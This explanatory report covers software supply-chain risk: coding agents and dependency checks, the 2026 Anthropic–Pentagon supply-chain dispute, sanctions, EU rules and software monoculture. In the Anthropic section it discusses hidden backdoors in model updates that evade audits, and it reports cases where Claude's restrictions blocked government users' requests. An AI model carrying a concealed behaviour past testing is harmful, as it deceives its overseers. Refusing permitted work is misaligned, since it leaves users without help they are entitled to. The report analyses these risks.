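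In nine trials (0.5%), the agent opened a signal file before deciding whether to install. No agent ran a command to verify one. In a smaller test with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6, an agent opened a signal file in one of 194 trials. Half of the main trials required approval before each command, which made no visible difference, although a script approved every command.

Agents in Shan's audit had little reason to check, because they installed from a local copy rather than a registry, on a machine with no network, and nobody asked them to verify anything. The audit is good evidence that agents ignore these signals, but it had no human comparison group, so it can't show that they check less than people do. Most developers probably don't verify signatures by hand either. Defenses such as provenance will do little for agents unless the installer, or the program that runs the agent, does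 the checking.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a check of this kind. Before an agent can save its list of dependencies, YUL looks up each one in the registry. It blocks names that don't exist and versions that aren't the latest, and returns a message with what to use instead. The tests covered 60 tasks, run three times each. Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. With YUL, 93% of Claude's outdated choices and 96% of DeepSeek's ended up on the latest version. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's messages as a possible attack because they mentioned versions newer than its training data.

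YUL's weakness is that it treats the newest version as the safest. This makes sense when the danger is an old bug, but not during an attack like ChainDrop, in which the newest version of keyv was poisoned. Because YUL rejects any version range that excludes the latest release, it would probably have prompted agents to move projects from version 5 to the infected version 6. The optional seven-day wait in Ruby's installers follows the opposite rule. A combined rule might take the newest version that is at least a week old, with exceptions for announced security fixes.

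YUL also can't distinguish a slopsquatted package from a real one, since the name exists once a criminal has registered it. YUL makes the registry matter more, because every dependency an agent lists must now match what the registry returns.

### Writing the function instead

Newer models more often write custom code instead of installing anything. Given Amplifying's requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose custom code 11% of the time and Fable 5 chose it 21.4% of the time. For caching (storing recent results for reuse), the share rose from zero to 57%. Some of that code replaced hosted services rather than packages, and much of it looks temporary. All 16 caches that Fable 5 wrote came with a note naming Redis, a standard caching product, as the later replacement.

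The YUL experiment supports the same conclusion. Each npm task centered on one of the registry's most downloaded packages, yet in 21 of 30 runs without YUL, Opus 5.5 finished without declaring any package. Many of npm's most popular packages are tiny, which probably explains why npm stood out.

Singla and Davis (July 2026) tested whether an agent can remove packages that a project already uses. They paired each of nine JavaScript packages with 20 projects that used it, for 180 pairs. Every project first had to build cleanly and pass its own tests. An agent running Claude Opus then found each place where the project's own code called the package, wrote a local replacement for just those uses, and deleted the package from the dependency list. It reran the tests and repaired what it had broken. Then the researchers ran the original tests again.

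Of the 64,634 checks that passed before the replacements, 64,477 (99.8%) still passed afterward. That figure slightly overstates the success, since one failed check can mean a broken feature. Counted by project, 166 of the 180 replacements (92%) kept everything working. The replacements were much smaller than the originals, making an average of 5.6 functions or other parts available to the rest of the program instead of 82.

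| Package | What it does | Projects with no new failures, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoid | Makes random identifiers | 20 |
| zod | Checks that data has the right form | 20 |
| chalk | Colors text in a terminal | 19 |
| change-case | Converts names between styles | 19 |
| axios | Sends web requests | 18 |
| express | Runs a web server | 18 |
| postcss | Transforms style sheets | 18 |
| semver | Compares version numbers | 18 |
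| lodash | General utilities | 16 |

The failures came from behavior that is hard to infer from a project's calls to a package. Some replacements for lodash copied nested data incorrectly, and some for semver mishandled test releases. Replacements for express and axios failed when other tools relied on the exact form of the original. A few generated objects also failed checks that they belonged to a particular class. Singla and Davis give zod as an example, although all 20 zod replacements passed in their results.

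The method removes only a project's direct use of a package. In the made-up dependency tree of the booking page, an agent could replace the date picker, and date-math would no longer be needed. But color-codes would stay, because the logger inside the web framework also uses it. If a real project names ten packages and pulls in hundreds more, most of them would remain after an agent replaced several of the ten.

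### Replacing a formatter and a cryptography library

Suppose the developer wants to turn field names such as `customerPhoneNumber` into `customer-phone-number` for her page. There are packages for this, but an agent can write the function:

```
function toDashes(name) {
  return name
    .replace(/([a-z0-9])([A-Z])/g, "$1-$2")
    .replace(/[\s_]+/g, "-")
    .toLowerCase();
}
```

The first replacement puts a dash between a lowercase letter or digit and the capital after it. The second turns spaces and underscores into dashes, and the last step makes everything lowercase. The function gets some inputs wrong, such as `customerPDFFile`, which becomes `customer-pdffile`. But if the booking page has 15 field names, she can run the function on all of them and read the results in a minute. If she misses a mistake, the page shows an ugly name or fails to find a field, and somebody notices. She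 no longer depends on a maintainer she didn't know, and she has lost almost nothing by writing the function herself.

The page also has to check that deposits are real. When a customer pays, the payment company sends the server a message with a 64-digit hexadecimal code, computed from the message and a secret the company shares with the shop. The server recomputes the code and checks that the two match. An agent could write this check without a cryptography library and test the computation against published examples.

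The obvious way to write the comparison is unsafe. It checks the characters from left to right and stops at the first wrong one. It accepts every correct code and rejects every wrong one, so all the tests pass, but it takes very slightly longer when more of the first characters are right. An attacker can invent a message saying that a deposit arrived, try all 16 values for the first character, keep the one that takes longest to check, and move on to the second. This takes at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 guesses, instead of about 10⁷⁷ to guess the whole code at once. Each guess must be repeated many times because network delays hide such tiny differences, but a patient attacker may still succeed.

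Established libraries take the same time to compare codes wherever the error is. The benchmark proposed by Singla and colleagues includes a very similar task and counts homemade cryptography as unsafe even if it passes the tests. Singla and Davis also think that replacing security-sensitive code is risky, and they left cryptography libraries out of their nine packages.

Code can use the cryptography built into most JavaScript runtimes instead of importing it from a registry or implementing it from scratch. The nanoid replacement that Singla and Davis print, for example, gets its random numbers from the runtime. The developer then needs no registry package, but she relies on whoever makes the runtime, which for Bun is Anthropic.

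### Who ships the security fixes?

When someone finds a flaw in a cryptography package, its maintainer publishes a fixed version and the registry distributes it. Scanning tools compare the package names and versions in each project with lists of known flaws, and projects that accept new versions automatically get the fix at their next build. The Shai-Hulud worm also spread through new package versions distributed by a registry.

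A thief with a stolen publishing token can't poison a local copy, and nobody can withdraw it as Koçulu withdrew left-pad. But nobody can repair it from outside either, and a scanner has no package name or version to look for. Singla and Davis want developers to record the source of each replacement and watch the original package for changes. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the maintenance work that people used packages to avoid.

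Regenerating the formatter removes a controlling party and passes almost no control to the model's maker. The model wrote six lines once, the developer can read them, and the maker cannot change them later. The developer's agent was already editing the project, so the maker gains little control that it didn't already have.

This is less true of larger replacements. If an agent writes 3,000 lines that nobody on the team understands, the team will need an agent to maintain them, and losing access to a good one will hurt more than before. The maker of a hosted agent also receives the team's source code, while a registry records only that somebody downloaded a package.

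Copies that one model writes may also share a flaw. If a popular model writes the leaky comparison into 10,000 projects, the result is much like a vulnerable package with 10,000 users, except that it has no maintainer and no list of who uses it. The maker of a hosted model might be able to trace and warn the affected customers if it kept records of their sessions, or it could release a model that finds the flaw. The maker of an open-weight model could not trace them, and neither maker has clearly taken on the duty to respond.

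OpenSSF's forecast for this year suggests that registries are not losing traffic yet. Agents seem likely to replace small packages first, since these are easy to write and check. This would reduce the power of maintainers like Koçulu and leave registries with the large frameworks and security libraries that few people should rewrite.

Suppose the shop's developer has moved on when someone discovers the flaw in the signature check. If she used a package and didn't pin its version, the next automatic build will probably install the fix, but if her agent wrote the check, the flaw will remain until someone thinks to ask about it.

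## What can governments do to suppliers, and through them?

Every registry, build service and model maker is based in a country whose government can give it orders. Governments also buy software, which may give suppliers some leverage over them. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic each tried to exert power over the other in a dispute about how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude.

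### Two forbidden uses

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

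The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes what happened next, most of which neither side disputes. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

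Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

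Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, had also written the department's risk assessment. On the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The formal letter arrived the same day.

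### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In a four-page assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. The department would then be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic replied that it had no way to do this. It hands a finished model to the department or a main contractor, and that copy does not change. Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. A new version replaces the old one only after the department and its cloud providers have tested and approved it. The version for national security users includes a monitor that records a risk score for each request, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The contract forbade the two uses, but Anthropic had no technical means to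 enforce it.

The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its argument changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version, and that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

The fear of a poisoned update is harder to dismiss. Lin relied on the department's testing, and the government did not show that the tests were inadequate. But in the experiments on secret loyalties, auditors who did not know what to look for found nothing, so a determined supplier could probably get a hidden behavior past ordinary tests. That is true of every supplier of AI models, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of this kind. Its case against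 Anthropic in particular rested on a loss of trust, which it attributed to the contract dispute, Anthropic's statements to the press and an executive's questions about one military use of Claude.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, and each led to a different court.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and covers national security systems. Congress defined the risk as the possibility that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Anthropic challenged this designation in the federal district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

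The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, codified in part at 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers a wider range of information systems, and its definition of supply chain risk refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. The law blog Notice & Comment calls the act rarely used. Companies challenge orders under it directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

In March, Lin blocked the measures before her, and on August 27 she ruled against the government. She found that it had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also read the 2010 law as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Michael had finished the assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result, although the department's rules required a different under secretary to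 write it. The law also requires considering milder measures, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas. It found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and that Anthropic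 had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A model can cause such a failure without a kill switch, by refusing a request at the wrong moment.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had told lawyers that "for the life of me" she could not see the evidence, Law & Crime reported.

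### The best case for each side

The government's best argument is that commanders have to know in advance what their tools will do, and it holds even if no supplier would sabotage its software. A supplier that reserves the right to judge lawful uses adds an uncertainty that commanders can't plan around. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

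The department also has a practical reason to want more than the right to stop buying, because Claude can enter its systems as part of a contractor's product. Ending the department's own contract with Anthropic would not remove Claude from those products. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already limit the use of subcontractors that the government has barred.

Anthropic's best argument is that a buyer that can't accept a contract term normally buys from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to make that easier. Congress wrote these laws for suppliers that might secretly sabotage a system. If a supplier can get the same label for refusing a term, any company that bargains with the department risks getting it. Anthropic says in its request for a rehearing, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary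 "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The tech industry group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), also objects that the court widened the meaning of a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

The government's conduct also helps Anthropic. It gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the two restrictions were already in place. In April, after the designation, White House officials were discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the company was a saboteur.

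Anthropic has the stronger argument about access, and the government has largely abandoned its own. The government is more persuasive in arguing that it need not use a supplier it distrusts, and Lin agrees. The rest of the dispute is about how far the government can act on that distrust beyond its own purchases.

### Can both rulings stand?

The two rulings are compatible as orders. Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under the 2018 law. Lin did not require the department to use Claude, and the D.C. Circuit did not revive the government-wide ban or the ban on contractors. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain while other agencies remain free to buy it. The different outcomes may also be partly due to the laws' wording, since "any person" in the 2018 law is easier to satisfy than "an adversary" in the 2010 law.

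The courts' reasoning is much harder to reconcile. Both looked at the same few weeks and asked whether the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and whether it had given fair notice. They gave opposite answers to both questions, and the wording of the two laws doesn't explain either disagreement. The D.C. Circuit's opinion does not bind Lin, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The government's appeal of her March injunction had been on hold there until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts end up disagreeing, the Supreme Court may have to settle it.

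On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The administration is also divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that a senior defense official had reaffirmed Anthropic's exclusion after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

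### Who had power over whom?

Anthropic could refuse a contract term or decline to sell the next version, but it could not alter or disable the copies the department already had. Refusing to sell would still have hurt the department, because old models go out of date quickly. The government clearly felt somewhat dependent on Anthropic. Trump allowed six months for the change and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

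The government had more ways to put pressure on Anthropic, though not all of them were legal:

| What the government did or threatened | Legal basis | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying Claude for the military | Ordinary purchasing power | Nobody disputes it |
| Keep Claude out of national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Lin struck it down |
| Keep Claude out of the department's supply chain, including contractors' work | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
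| Make every federal agency stop using Claude | The president's order | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Forbid military contractors any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin struck it down |
| Force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | Defense Production Act | Hegseth only threatened it |

The threats affected companies that had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic, as the plaintiff, estimated that in the worst case the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing in the spring, although Lin's injunction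 was protecting the company by then.

Contractors also had to work out whether they could still write code with Claude. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports the Justice Department's position that a designation under the 2010 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, although the department could forbid it in some other way. This makes sense if the danger is that Claude stops working during an operation, because the finished software no longer needs Claude, but it makes much less sense if the danger is a poisoned model, since code is one of the easiest ways for such a model to do harm.

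The 2018 law may be stricter, and many contractors will not want to risk testing whether it is. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### Sanctions and code hosting

Governments can also make suppliers cut off their users. In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea, because US sanctions apply to an American company's services wherever its customers live. Users there could still reach public repositories but lost private ones and paid features, often without warning. GitHub's chief executive at the time, Nat Friedman, said the company was only doing what the law required and that users could recover private code by making it public, though this was little help to programmers whose private repositories held clients' work.

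Sanctions law gave the United States the power to cut others off from code hosting, a power Farrell and Newman thought it lacked in internet communications.

GitHub spent about two years seeking US Treasury permission to restore its service in Iran, and announced in January 2021 that it had a license to offer all its services there, including private repositories. Syrian developers had to wait until 2025, when the US government eased its restrictions on their country. Crimea remained under embargo, and in February 2022 the United States imposed similar rules on the Russian-held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. Iranian developers got their accounts back because an American company lobbied for them, and the Treasury can withdraw the license.

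Suppliers sometimes block more than sanctions require. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, and GitHub took down its source code and suspended its developers' accounts. A month later the Treasury explained that the sanctions did not forbid publishing or discussing the code, and GitHub restored it. Companies in GitHub's position have reason to block too much, because it angers only a few users and lowers their risk of prosecution.

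Sanctions can also affect individual maintainers. In October 2024 the leaders of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. They could still download and copy the kernel, like anyone else, but they lost their official role in deciding what goes into it.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not happen in the same way in Europe. The European Union's strongest new power over software suppliers comes from product rules that apply to all of them. The Cyber Resilience Act, which took effect in December 2024, covers nearly every product with software in it that companies sell in the EU. Most of its duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to build products securely,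 check the components they use and provide security fixes, normally for at least five years. These duties apply whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

National authorities in the EU will be able to order a product off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide sales. This is also a power to exclude a supplier, and for many companies the EU market is worth far more than Pentagon contracts. But a supplier can read the requirements beforehand, and authorities have to show that its product fails to meet them.

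The reporting duties took effect first, on September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reports of severe security incidents follow a similar timetable.

In 2023, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter that governments would be collecting details of unfixed flaws. These details would be valuable to spies, including the governments' own. The final text lets authorities delay passing on a report in some circumstances, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk.

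Open-source developers feared that earlier drafts would give them the duties of a manufacturer for software they gave away. The Act now leaves out software that nobody supplies commercially, and it creates a lighter role, the open-source software steward, for organizations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Authorities can't fine a steward, but it has to write a security policy, cooperate with them and report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in the development.

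Lasse Collin would not have been a steward, since only organizations can be, so the Act would have given him neither duties nor help. Companies that sold products containing xz would still have had to check it and tell him about any flaw they found. That might have led a few more people to look at the project, but companies may also decide that running a scanner is enough.

### US federal software rules

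The United States tried to use the government's buying power in a similar way after the SolarWinds hack. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which told agencies to set security standards for the software they buy. The standards agency NIST published a list of secure development practices. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use software only if its maker had attested to following them, and CISA published the attestation form in March 2024.

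An attestation is only a promise, like the security statement SolarWinds had on its website. But a false attestation to the government can bring legal trouble, which gave suppliers a reason to check before signing. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, Biden ordered a stricter system in which suppliers would also send evidence and CISA would verify it.

President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the attestation requirement, calling the process unproven and burdensome, and left each agency to decide what to ask of its suppliers. Agencies may still use the form. About five weeks after the withdrawal, Hegseth designated Anthropic. This was the administration's harshest measure against a supplier, although the administration had never accused Anthropic of breaking the rules it had loosened.

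### Building national alternatives

A country that fears being cut off from part of the software supply chain can build its own version of that part. European governments became more worried about this in 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to move to openDesk, an open-source office suite backed by the German government.

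Europe has built several alternatives to American code hosts. The European Commission runs one for its own projects, and Germany has openCode for public administration. Codeberg, a Berlin nonprofit whose members elect its leaders, accepts open-source projects from anywhere. It hosts a few hundred thousand projects, compared with hundreds of millions on GitHub. Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria started in 2016, keeps copies of public source code from GitHub and many other places, so the code would survive a cut-off. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on components that everyone uses, including OpenSSH. In France, Mistral publishes open-weight models, including some for writing code.

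These projects protect stored code better than they protect developers' daily work. A German ministry can keep its source code on openCode, but its developers will still fetch most of their JavaScript packages from npm, which Microsoft owns.

China started earlier and has gone further, partly because the United States showed it how a company could be cut off from American software. In May 2019 Washington restricted American exports to the Chinese phone maker Huawei, and Google had to stop supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei responded with its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and by 2024 it had a version that no longer ran Android apps. Even for a company of Huawei's size this took five years, and it lost most of its phone sales abroad in the process.

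In 2020 China's industry ministry chose a group led by Gitee, a Chinese code host, to build a national platform for open-source projects. Chinese companies also make the leading open-weight models. Using domestic hosting and models protects Chinese developers from the US government but makes them more dependent on their own. In May 2022 Gitee closed many public repositories until staff had reviewed their contents. Since September 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. When engineers at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java package, they told its maintainers first, and the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months.

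China's mirrors, which are local copies of foreign registries, are less independent than its code hosts. The best-known npm mirror, run by people at Alibaba, makes downloads faster and would keep old packages available if npm blocked China, but new versions still have to come from npm. A mirror can also fail without any action by npm. In January 2024 the security certificate for this mirror's old web address expired, and installations failed for every project that still used that address.

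## Is concentrated or distributed control safer?

Moving one step of the supply chain to a Chinese mirror or a European code host changes who controls that step but still leaves it with a single owner. Whether spreading control over many owners is safer depends mostly on whether each owner can do harm alone. The arithmetic below illustrates how much difference this makes, using made-up percentages because nobody has measured the real ones.

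### Three hundred maintainers or three checkers

Suppose the repair shop's booking page needs 300 packages, each with its own maintainer, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of taking over any given package in a year, independently of the others. The page is safe only if every package is. The chance that attackers take over at least one is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = about 26%.

Even if each maintainer is 99.9% reliable, the shop has a one in four chance of running malicious code. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 39 maintainers behind an average npm package in 2018, and with that many the chance would fall to about 4%.

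Now suppose that a new version goes out only if at least two of three independent checkers approve it, and that each has a 1% chance of approving a version that an attacker has altered. The altered version gets through if exactly two checkers fail or if all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = about 0.03%.

Suppose three checkers each have an independent 1% chance of approving a malicious release. Requiring two of them to approve is about 33 times safer than relying on one. Requiring all three would cut the risk to one in a million, but then any of them could hold up a release. If each checker were unavailable 1% of the time, about 3% of releases would get stuck, including urgent security fixes.

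Extra parties make a program less safe when each can compromise it alone, and safer when they check each other. In most dependency trees, each party can compromise the program alone, because a package can normally be installed with only its own maintainer's approval.

### One supplier or ten

Distribution can also mean that several suppliers do the same job for different customers. If every supplier has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the expected share of users affected is 1% whether one supplier serves everyone or ten suppliers each serve a tenth of users.

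Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, independently of the others. If one supplier serves everyone, all users are hit once a century on average. If ten suppliers each serve a tenth of users, at least one fails in almost one year in ten, but usually only a tenth of users are affected. Two or more fail in the same year about 0.4% of the time, and the chance that all ten do is 1 in 10²⁰.

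Even when the average damage is the same, one failure that hits everyone is often much worse than ten smaller ones. If one hospital's computers stop, ambulances can drive to the next hospital, unless it uses the same software and its computers have stopped too. For bicycle shops' booking pages, a simultaneous failure would hardly matter.

A big supplier may also be more careful. If it had a 0.2% chance of failure a year, the expected harm would be a fifth of that from the ten small suppliers, but it would still have about a 4% chance of failing everyone at least once in 20 years. Much of the disagreement about concentration is about whether the lower expected harm is worth the risk of everyone being hit at once.

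### Where independence breaks down

All of this assumes that the parties fail independently. If a tenth of each checker's 1% failure rate comes from a blind spot all three share, the risk of an altered version getting through rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. If half of it is shared, the risk is 0.5%. If the three checkers are three companies' review tools running on the same AI model, the risk could be close to 1%, and the second and third checkers would add almost no protection.

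A customer may not notice that two tools resell the same model, since they can have different brand names and separate bills. Using different models is safer, though their mistakes overlap too.

Parties can be linked in other ways. A government can give the same order to every checker based in its country. The Shai-Hulud worm spread from one npm maintainer to another by using each stolen publishing token to help steal more.

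### The monoculture debate

Security specialists were arguing about this long before AI models wrote code. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that the world's reliance on Windows had created a monoculture, a farming term for a population in which everything is vulnerable to the same disease. Windows then had about 94% of the US consumer market.

Geer and colleagues distinguished two dangers to society. One is an attack on something unique, such as an airport's radar, which its owner can spend enough money to guard. The other is a cascade, in which each infected machine infects the next, and this is easy when nearly all machines have the same flaws. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns but not against a cascade, because the spares run the same software. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to require that no operating system run on more than half the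 computers in a critical industry. They opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company because they thought this would only produce two monopolies.

Both sides had interests at stake. The publisher, CCIA, was a trade group that had long criticized Microsoft. The day after publication, Geer lost his job at a security firm that did business with Microsoft. His objection was not specific to Windows, though. *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003) reports him saying that a Linux monoculture "would be just as bad".

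Two years later Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, applied the formula from the 300 packages to office computers, assuming that one infection spreads to all of them. In a company with 5,000 machines, a risk of 1 in 7,200 per machine gives an even chance that every machine is infected. With 100,000 machines, a risk of 1 in 144,000 per machine gives the same chance.

The critics mostly accepted that monoculture is dangerous but objected to diversity as the remedy. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that airlines standardize on a few types of aircraft to save money, although a design fault could ground the whole fleet. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst quoted by Olavsrud, argued that a company with several operating systems has to deal with the flaws of all of them. Bradner (2004) agreed that an attack would put only about 10% of an organization at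 risk if it used ten systems from ten vendors, but saw no way to find more than three.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also argued that diversity divides experts' attention, and that one system they have locked down can be safer than two they haven't. A network is about as secure as its weakest part, he wrote, so a second operating system gives attackers a second way in.

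That last objection is correct if the attacker wants to spy, since one way in may be enough. It is much weaker if the attacker wants to shut everything down. The SolarWinds intruders were spies, and a second monitoring program would have given them another possible entrance. Had they wanted to cause a shutdown instead, a second program would have helped customers keep operating.

A workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, divided the problem differently. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports the findings:

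- **Configuration attacks** exploit bad settings. A monoculture helps, because experts can get one standard setup right. The participants believed that these attacks were the most common, but had no data.
- **Technology attacks** exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes them worse, because one flaw opens every machine.
- **Trust attacks** exploit the trust that one machine places in another. They need separate defenses, whether or not the machines are alike.

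The workshop suggested keeping one product but having the computer randomly rearrange each copy in memory. An attack written for one copy then usually crashes another instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination "a very sensible defense". The defense helps little where a crash would itself be a disaster, and it doesn't help against a malicious update from the supplier, which works however the memory is arranged.

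The evidence on software diversity is still thin. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron et al., 2021) found in simulations that diversity does not necessarily make a network safer, because the result depends on how vulnerable the alternatives are.

AI could weaken the cost objection, because a coding agent might write ten different versions of a component for little more than the price of one. But if one model wrote all ten, they would probably contain some of the same mistakes.

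### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent test of concentrated control was an accident involving Falcon, a security program sold by CrowdStrike. Falcon runs deep inside Windows so that it can monitor everything else on the machine. If Falcon crashes there, Windows crashes too.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new rules for detecting attacks. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one rule needed 21 values, but the company's Falcon software supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st place, so Falcon had never tried to read it. The new rule made Falcon read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

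CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for new rules, but the checker relied on the same wrong definition as the rule's author, in which Falcon would supply 21 pieces of information. The checker therefore could not catch the mistake.

The company withdrew the rules after an hour and 18 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That was fast, but the update had already crashed millions of machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, so companies with mixed systems kept part of their operations running.

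Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet the outage grounded planes and closed businesses, because nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers. Geer and colleagues proposed a 50% cap for operating systems, but a similar cap on a supplier's share of all computers would not have applied to CrowdStrike. A useful cap would have to be based on how many airlines or hospitals depend on a supplier.

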